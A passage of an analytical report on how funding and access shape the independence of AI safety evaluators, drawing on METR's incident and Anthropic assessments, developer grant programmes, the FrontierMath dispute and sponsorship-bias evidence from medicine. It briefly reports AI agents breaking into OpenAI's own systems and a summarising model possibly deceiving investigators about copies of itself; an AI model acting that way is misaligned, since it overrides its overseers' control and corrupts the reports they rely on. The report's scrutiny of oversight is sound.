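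OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate and publish. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and seven specific questions. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. Both sides agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was non-public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others. In response to OpenAI's comments, METR also made changes beyond factual corrections, to the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

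In other respects OpenAI was generous. The original plan allowed the investigators two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had complained of gaps in a draft. OpenAI probably wanted more than a quick endorsement.

The free credits created a less obvious dependence. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read much of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR warns that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents, and that it cannot rule out deliberate deception. This weakens the evidence no matter who paid for the credits, but an evaluator that gets one company's models free has less reason to buy access to a competitor's to check the summaries.

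METR repeated that it stood by its conclusions. It also said it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. This pressure came from concern for the public, who would lose if developers stopped asking for help, but it encourages a softer report just as a fee does. Refusing developers' money does not reduce it.

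The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside experts to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### The missing evidence in November

METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company study in late 2026. Its website still listed only one Frontier Risk Report in October, and no second one seems to have appeared since. On 5 November METR published two reports about Anthropic alone, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff.

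The new terms addressed one of the weaknesses of the spring pilot by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) prominently states that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table lists which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

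METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. A sceptic who thinks the right figure is 40% therefore has very little published reasoning to dispute.

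Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied to this complaint in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

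That is a serious argument for keeping the details out of a public report, but it doesn't rule out showing them to someone else. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning and publish only whether it agreed, and competitors would learn nothing from that.

METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, which had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Because METR contradicted a company whose goodwill it needed, this is better evidence of independence than any policy document.

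The test is imperfect. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. Some investors would be pleased to hear that the company was developing its models twice as fast as before, but less pleased that it might have missed its own warning line. The disagreement over the threshold is therefore better evidence about METR than the headline figure.

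### Donors, spouses and shares

Developer money can also reach an evaluator indirectly, through a donor who owns shares in the developer. Suppose a donor owns $500 million of shares and gives an evaluator $2 million a year. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $5 million, more than two years of grants. This tie is looser than a fee, because the donor does not choose the test or approve the text, and may sincerely want the investment scrutinized. But the evaluator's staff may know where the donor's money comes from, which could influence their work.

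Most of the discussion of such ties concerns Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says the grantmaker has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. The same article later gives $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011, and then says that an expected $37.8 billion from Anthropic's founders is about seven times as much. That comparison implies a total of about $5.4 billion, so the second use of $336 million is probably a mistake.

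The claim that Coefficient Giving is the field's dominant funder is more reliable than the number. The article cites Coefficient Giving's own post, "AI safety and security need more funders", as acknowledging the problem.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. His biography on METR's website, *Holden Karnofsky*, disclosed the marriage and the financial interest it gave him in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Karnofsky has publicly called his conflict of interest significant and said that the policies he supports would, if anything, reduce the value of the family's shares.

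The article found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. It also says that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, which looks too strong. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* has sections on disclosing and resolving conflicts and on conflicts in investigating and recommending grants. The policy may work badly, but critics should address it rather than write as if it didn't exist.

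According to the article, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The article also describes him as the main funder of SaferAI, which scores developers on their safety practices and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so Anthropic may rank first because the other developers are worse, not because of favoritism. The article includes no reply from Tallinn, the fund or SaferAI, so these claims rest on the article alone.

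METR's current list of supporters includes money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and pooled funds from Longview Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts both among the main channels of this network, yet presents METR as having escaped it. The list does not name Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. METR refuses money from Anthropic's employees but, if the article is right about Tallinn, accepts some through a fund backed by one of Anthropic's early investors. METR discloses both facts, and the sums may be small, but its rule restricts money from employees more tightly than money from owners.

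These ties could grow. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth but named no recipients. The article's $37.8 billion figure comes from that promise. If some of the money reaches the foundations that support evaluators, an evaluator could refuse all money from Anthropic and still depend on the value of Anthropic's shares.

A more direct conflict arises when an evaluator's employee owns shares in the developer. Someone who leaves a developer with $2 million of its stock and joins an evaluator would lose $100,000 if her report cut the share price by 5%. She may be unable to sell the stock, because private companies often restrict sales. Apollo Research keeps staff with such interests off the evaluation, which works if a firm has enough other staff to do it.

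Job moves are harder to manage, because evaluators need people who know how developers work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard. In the autumn of 2025 METR hired Tom Cunningham, an economist whose most recent job was as a data scientist at OpenAI. Such hires bring knowledge that outsiders could not get from documents, and a former employee may be a developer's toughest critic. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer is more worrying because, unlike a former employee, they have a reason to impress it. This was the concern with the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment.

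### What refusal costs

Evaluators compete for staff with the companies they evaluate. Kahn reports that people with the right mix of skills often receive lucrative offers from the developers they would audit. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes says it lacks talent, not money.

METR's finances support her claim. It had around 35 employees in the autumn of 2026. If all of them earned the top salary, the payroll would be $17.6 million a year, and the $71 million in new commitments would cover it for four years. Computing and other costs would shorten that, but METR's difficulty in hiring clearly does not result from refusing fees. As a nonprofit, it could not offer employees shares even if it charged developers.

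The fees would also be modest. METR's website listed seven assessments from the first nine months of 2026. If METR had charged $1 million for each, the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range for a deeper audit, it would have earned $7 million, about a tenth of what donors promised in six months.

Refusing developers' money is a larger sacrifice for less famous organisations. By January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year with all costs included, less than METR's top salary alone. AVERI's rule of thumb that no donor gives a majority is also weaker than it sounds, because it would allow one donor to give 40%. If that donor left, AVERI would lose the funding for five or six of the 14 staff.

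Donations can also vary greatly from year to year. In November 2025 METR was looking for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work, and nine months later it had commitments worth nearly five times that total. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found from Redwood Research's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. Those figures may exaggerate the drop, because American charities can record a multi-year grant as income in the year it is promised. Redwood also had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate, but an organisation in that position still has to think about its next donor.

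Donors' preferences can also bias results. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform that closed, described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not neutral, since Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, but the incentive he describes is real. Many donors give to AI safety because they fear a catastrophe. If they would renew a $300,000 grant 90% of the time after an alarming report but 60% of the time after a reassuring one, a reassuring report would cost the evaluator $90,000 in expected income from the next grant alone. The evaluator would then have an incentive to exaggerate the risks.

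METR has published reassuring findings, which is some evidence that it resists the pressure to frighten its donors into giving more. In May it concluded that rogue agents could not yet have made themselves hard to stop, and in November it found that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low.

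## Developer grants for independent research

With a grant, a developer pays researchers to pursue their own questions within limits it announced beforehand, whereas with a contract it pays for the answer to a question of its own. Grant recipients usually own their results and decide when to publish them, while a contractor owes the client a report, which the client may own. A grant therefore gives a developer less control over any one finding than a contract does, but it can have more influence on which questions people study, because researchers plan their work around the money on offer.

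### From the call for proposals to the next grant

A university researcher might want to know whether a chatbot's flattery harms its users. The developer may have caused the flattery by training the model to please people, so evidence of harm could embarrass the company and be expensive to act on.

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship pays outsiders for about five months of research, from September 2026 to February 2027. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) lists its priority areas, which include robustness, ethics, oversight of AI agents and "high-severity misuse domains". Research on chatbot flattery could fit under ethics, while research on criminal misuse has its own category. Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, was less prescriptive in August 2026. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several directions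 and invites proposals outside them, but the grants are only for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which the company had just released itself.

The developer then chooses which proposals to fund. OpenAI looks for research ability, technical judgement and the capacity to finish the work, and it asks for letters of reference but no particular degree. These criteria are sensible, but they leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Outsiders never see the rejected proposals, so they can't tell, for example, whether OpenAI turned down ten proposals on flattery or received none.

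OpenAI's fellows get a monthly stipend and help with computing costs. Thinking Machines pays only in credits, up to $50,000 per grant, for Tinker, its model-training service. Credits can't pay a research assistant or buy time on a competitor's model, so a researcher who accepts them will study what Tinker can run. The credits probably cost the developer less than their face value.

Fellows also get credits for OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Our researcher could therefore measure how much a released model flatters people, but not find out which training decision caused the flattery or whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed it.

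OpenAI expects fellows to produce a substantial piece of work by the end of the fellowship, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing models). Help Net Security mentions no right for OpenAI to approve the work, but OpenAI's staff mentor the fellows. A mentor can save a fellow months by explaining how the models behave, but can also influence the research with a casual remark that a result on flattery seems less interesting than one on robustness.

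The grant ends in February. A contractor who wants more work has a reason to soften its report, but the researcher can publish the flattery paper as she wrote it and still please her funder by proposing something safer next time.

### Shaping a field without changing a result

If many researchers make that choice, they can change what a whole field appears to have found. Suppose 100 research groups each publish one honest paper a year. Fifty groups study how people misuse AI models, and 20% of their papers find the developer at fault. The other fifty study how developers design the models, and 60% of their papers find the developer at fault. In total, 40 of the 100 papers find the developer at fault.

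The developer now gives grants to the groups that study misuse, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. This brings the total to 200 papers, of which 60, or 30%, blame the developer, down from 40% before.

A minister who asks what most of the research has found will get a more comforting answer, even though nobody has altered a result and there are more critical papers than before. Checking the papers individually wouldn't reveal the problem, because every paper is sound. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mechanism in other industries, where companies can bias the scientific record by supporting scientists whose topics and methods already tend to suit the companies.

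A developer may have honest reasons for its priorities. For example, it sees misuse every day and can act on research about it. Governments and foundations also have priorities, but they don't usually sell the product being studied.

### Who runs the main programmes

The AI Safety Fund supports independent research on the products of companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Developers and philanthropists pay for the fund jointly. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes the Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, as its independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

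In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants, chosen from over 100 proposals and worth more than $5 million in total. The calls for proposals dated from Meridian's time and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but names no reviewers. The Forum will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, which leaves applicants less freedom to choose their own questions.

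Three of the 11 recipients also evaluate developers' models. SecureBio tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, Faculty leads the evaluation that Anthropic buys from Accenture, and Apollo Research works for OpenAI. Apollo has a policy of refusing separate grants from organisations it evaluates. The wording of that policy may not cover a grant from a shared fund, but some of this fund's money came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

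The Alignment Project keeps its funders further from the selection of projects. Britain's AI Security Institute created it to fund research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of a total that had passed £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government named the first 60 projects, in eight countries, the same week and planned a second round for the summer.

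The institute selects the projects, and the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers OpenAI's grant. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI says it does not influence which projects are chosen and only increases the number of vetted projects that get funded. The timing supports this, since OpenAI could hardly have influenced a first round that was ready to be announced a day later.

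OpenAI still has ties to the project. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that an expert advisory board leads the project and includes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. Applicants who plan to criticise OpenAI might reasonably ask whether he sees their proposals, though his seat doesn't show that OpenAI picks projects. The institute also tests OpenAI's models, and a dispute over a test could now put part of its grant budget at risk.

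Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the Alignment Project, though Computer Weekly gives no amounts for them. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which its staff mentor outside researchers, and a programme that gives free credits to people who study AI safety. Anthropic selects the recipients of both.

| Programme | Amount | Who chooses the recipients | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
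| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | The fund's managers: Meridian at first, the Frontier Model Forum now | No sponsor approval reported |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly stipend, computing support and credits | OpenAI | OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Anthropic's fellowship and researcher access | Stipends for fellows, free credits for other researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic encourages fellows to publish |
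| Alignment Project | Over £27 million, typically £50,000 to £1 million per project | Britain's AI Security Institute | No sponsor approval reported |

These are small sums for the companies involved. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a contribution to independent assessment that would come to at least $10 million for each leading developer. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is less than that, and the whole AI Safety Fund is only just enough to cover one company's contribution. The fund equals about 5% of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in AI safety under its agreement with Accenture.

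The comparison is rough because Koivula and Tlaie had assessments in mind, not research, and Anthropic's figure covers far more than outside work. The total for OpenAI includes its gift but not the cost of its fellowships and free credits. OpenAI (2024) lists a separate grant programme for outside cybersecurity researchers.

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has shown that it can give larger sums with fewer conditions. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 American community organisations, an average of about $307,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients needn't use any particular AI product. These grants don't fund safety research, but a safety researcher with money on the same terms could study flattery without first fitting the project under one of the funder's listed topics.

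### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. It used new, unpublished problems so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The leading models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025).

On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had scored 25.2% on Epoch's benchmark. That day Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

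In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. The Decoder puts their number at more than 60. Epoch had made them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email, in case the answers leaked, while OpenAI, the developer with the most to gain from a high score, already had most of the answers.

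According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would hold back to run its own tests. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The public and many of the contributors thought the benchmark was independent research, although it was made under contract.

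Epoch also needed permission to name its funder. It asked before the November announcement but did not get permission until shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on LessWrong, writing that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said it had always been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, but had told only a few of them, and that this was its own failure, not OpenAI's.

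Readers worried most about the score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and one reader told him to get that in writing. A contributor replied that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much either, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems if its staff tried each experimental version of a model on FrontierMath and kept whichever did best. This would gradually fit its models to the test, which competitors couldn't do without the problems.

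Some contributors had a different grievance, because they had hoped to help the public notice dangerous progress in AI and might have refused to help a developer speed it up. One reader disagreed, thinking that informing the world justified giving a developer that help. Another accepted the funding and even OpenAI's access, and objected only to Epoch hiding them.

Besiroglu's apology described the held-back problems as if they already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the set was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score was honest, but The Decoder reports that he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. That version differed from the one in the December demonstration, and Epoch used a different set of problems and probably less computing power, so the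 gap between its result and OpenAI's doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

The damage came from the secrecy and from access that only the sponsor had. Readers who knew about both in December could have recognized the 25.2% figure as a company's claim about its own product. OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed any problems or suppressed any results.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry money and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Epoch still works for OpenAI, with two projects in 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data and one on software for checking answers to a set of open problems. Google DeepMind and xAI have also been clients. Epoch gives amounts for nearly all the large donations it receives, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for its commercial work, so readers can't tell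 whether OpenAI supplies 1% of its income or 20%.

Before taking on a partner, Epoch considers several questions, including whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the price is right. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures.

### Meta's election studies

Epoch's problem was mostly a lack of disclosure. Meta's role in its studies of the 2020 American election was public from the start, and the academics involved took no money from the company but still depended on it at almost every step.

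According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the political scientists Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud led the outside team and chose 15 other academics. They and Meta's researchers changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram around the election and surveyed those users about politics. One experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

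Meta paid for the studies. The academics declined to become temporary employees, which would have given them the raw data, because they wanted no financial tie to the company. Meta's staff therefore ran the analyses on users' data, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. The academics controlled the research design and had the final say over the conclusions. Meta could block work that threatened users' privacy or broke its legal obligations, and it refused to let the academics test new features they had devised.

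Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that they had "independence by permission" and the project should not be a model for others. He explains this conclusion in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

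In one of two examples Wagner gave Hendrix, the academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have had network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

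The other example was the order of the papers. Meta's researchers expected the experiments to show the smallest effects and recommended finishing those first. The academics agreed, partly because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a top journal. When the first four papers appeared in July 2023, many headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political division. Those headlines didn't require anyone to change a finding, and Wagner admits that the innocent explanation for the order fits the facts as well as the cynical one.

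Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023) that the results added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The experiments lasted about three months, during a campaign that was already dividing people, so they could reveal little about Facebook's effects over years.

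The academics defended the work. In Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, Tucker said the project showed how valuable it is for platforms to share their data. Two years later, team members González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) responded in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* to critics who said the researchers had let Meta control how the studies coded their variables. The two "strongly disagree" with that description, although they also think companies have too much power over access to data.

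Their critics responded in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that the team had relied on Meta's own classifiers, the software that sorts users and posts into categories. This is a fair criticism, since one of the studies used a Meta classifier to label users as conservative or liberal. The academics chose the classifier themselves, but outsiders can't easily check how well it worked.

The critics also raise a more serious problem in their reply. While the team was collecting data, Meta used "break glass" measures, emergency changes to its algorithm meant to reduce polarisation. The critics say none of the original papers explicitly mentioned them. If these measures had already made the ordinary feed less polarising, an experiment comparing it with an alternative would understate the harm the ordinary feed does in a normal month, even if the statistics were sound.

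By May 2025 the team had published six of at least 16 planned papers. Meta did not arrange a similar partnership for the 2024 election, and Tech Policy Press complained that Meta had also made its platforms harder for academics to study. A company that owns all the data can end a line of research by not offering researchers another partnership.

### Adding research or redirecting it

If good researchers are short of money, a developer's grant pays for work that wouldn't otherwise exist. If money is plentiful and researchers are few, the grant mostly moves researchers from one question to another. METR has had difficulty hiring despite its donations, which suggests that researchers are scarcer than money. But the AI Safety Fund turned down roughly nine in ten applicants, so some people evidently have plans but no money.

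The best evidence on redirection comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the articles revealed any such tie.

The ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which tests how individuals respond to false headlines, but rare in research on how the platforms work. That is the pattern to expect if companies would rather have scientists study users than products, and it resembles the example of the 100 research groups.

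This doesn't prove that the money caused the pattern. Companies may have drawn scientists towards studying misinformation, or they may have picked scientists who already studied it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. Experiments with human subjects may also need sponsors more than other kinds of research do. The study compared broad topics and didn't test whether sponsored papers reach conclusions more favorable to the companies than other papers on the same topic. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose some small ties of their own, including one author's role on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018.

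Selective support would still matter, because it concentrates influence. The top 10% of the 1,210 authors accounted for 79% of all years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a company tie. Authors this prolific often review and edit other scientists' work, and about a third of the academic editors in the sample had company ties.

Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI safety research, where the programmes are newer and much of the support comes as credits, which don't appear in lists of grants. Funders that score proposals could produce better evidence than a count by tracking the applicants who narrowly missed out. If most of the rejected projects never happened, the grants are probably adding research. If the applicants did the work with other money, the grants add less than they appear to. If they returned a year later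 with a project from the funder's list of priorities, the fund has redirected their research.

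## Evidence on whether funding changes findings

A funder can change what a field appears to have found by choosing which questions to support, without affecting any single answer. Whether money also changes the answers is harder to establish. If sponsored drug trials report better results than other trials, the sponsors may have biased them, or may have paid to test only drugs they already expected to work. The most convincing studies avoid this problem by comparing two measurements of the same thing, such as the emissions from one factory chimney or the credit risk of one bond, made by people paid by different parties. Researchers have done this for medicines, pollution and credit, but apparently not for AI models.

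### Drug and device trials

Medicine has by far the most evidence. In 2017, Lundh and four colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* through Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Their review combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

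The table lists the main results as risk ratios. Each ratio is the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
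| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would find the same. That gap is large enough to worry a doctor who reads only sponsored trials, but sponsored trials are still informative because many of them report results unfavorable to the sponsor.

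The row on harms is the most relevant to AI safety and also the least certain. Sponsored studies might be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely as others to report reassuring results on harms, and Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as very low quality. Medicine therefore has fairly good evidence that sponsorship is associated with more favorable findings about what a product can do, but very little on whether it is associated with more favorable findings about harm, which is what a safety evaluator has to judge. If Leicht is right that developers benefit from tests that make a model sound powerful, the row on whether products work might even be a reason to expect exaggerated reports of dangerous abilities.

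Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, as saying the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias. That seems too strong for this review alone. The reviewers rated the evidence on whether products work as moderate and the evidence on conclusions as low, and a comparison across different drugs can't rule out that companies are good at choosing drugs that work.

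Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed much of that doubt for psychiatric drugs. Researchers often test the same two drugs against each other in several trials with different sponsors, so she could compare results for the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker paid for the trial.

In one of Oostrom's examples, reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. If the 13 wins had fallen at random among the 17 trials, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would still have occurred about 12% of the time, so the example is less conclusive than it looks. Oostrom's case depends on the pattern across all her pairs of drugs, and no single pair could support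 it alone.

### Favourable results without false data

A sponsor can produce this pattern without inventing data, for example by testing its drug against a weak alternative. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials that three leading medical journals published between 2018 and 2020. The industry-funded trials more often had statistically significant positive results, and more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the treatment patients already get.

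The dose is another choice. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes work by Rochon and colleagues on trials that gave the two drugs at unequal doses. Most of these trials gave the sponsor's drug at the higher dose, which would tend to make it look more effective. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* adds less visible choices, including when to make comparisons and how to classify medical events. A sponsor can defend each choice on its own, and may sincerely believe the defence.

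A company can also make its drug look better by choosing which trials to publish. If two drugs are equally good and the maker of one runs 20 trials, its drug might win 10 and lose 10 by chance. If the company publishes all the wins but only four of the losses, readers see its drug win 10 of 14 trials, or 71%, even though every published trial is sound. Oostrom found that such selection was an important part of the sponsorship effect, while the length of the trials, the doses and the patients' characteristics explained little of it. Companies have also tried to stop others from publishing. *Pitfalls and Safeguards* cites a case in which a company tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine worked no better than a placebo.

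A published study's conclusion can still claim more than its results support. In the last row of the table, sponsored studies were about 17% less likely than others to have conclusions that agreed with their results.

A developer that funds AI testing can make the same choices. It can compare a new model with a weak predecessor instead of a safer competitor. The effort that testers put into an attack is the closest equivalent to a dose. The AI agents in Zou and colleagues' contest often failed only after repeated attacks, so a developer that pays for five attempts per rule may see no failures in a model that would have failed by the fiftieth. The developer can also write the conclusion itself when it summarizes an outside report in the system card.

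Checking a study's methods would not reliably reveal any of this. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. The two groups also didn't differ in selective outcome reporting, where a published trial leaves out some of what it measured. This is compatible with Oostrom's finding, which concerns whole trials that are never published and so can't be detected by reading the published ones, however carefully.

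An outsider who finds an AI evaluation's methods competent has therefore learned something about the tester's skill but little about the sponsor's influence. Readers of medical trials at least usually know who paid, since most trial reports declare their funding. Oostrom also suggests that registering trials before they start may overcome the bias, but AI evaluators have no comparable register.

### When sponsors have no effect, or the opposite one

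Some medical studies have found no link between funding and results. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* compared cardiovascular trials with and without industry involvement. The ratio between the two groups' estimates of benefit was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, and the researchers say they may have missed a real effect because there were few others for comparison.

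*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* is a more interesting exception. In the animal experiments it covers, researchers without industry money reported larger benefits. The difference persisted among studies that blinded their investigators and among studies that accounted for all their animals.

One plausible explanation is that a company about to pay for expensive human trials wants to know whether the drug works, since a misleadingly good result in rabbits would only lose it money later. An academic whose career depends on publishing striking results does not have this reason for caution. If so, the effect of a sponsor's money depends on how the sponsor plans to use the results. An AI developer that is still training a model has good reason to want accurate results from its testers, because it can fix the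 problems they find. Once it has set a launch date and needs a paragraph on the testing for the system card, a bad result is mostly an inconvenience. The same reasoning suggests that private reports to developers are more candid than public ones, but outsiders can't check this because they see only the public ones.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Most drug companies hire researchers to study a product. An AI evaluator who checks a developer's safety claims is more like an auditor than like one of these researchers, and the best evidence on auditors comes from western India.

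Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, and could hire a different one the next year. Auditors needed certification, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (around $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, would have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

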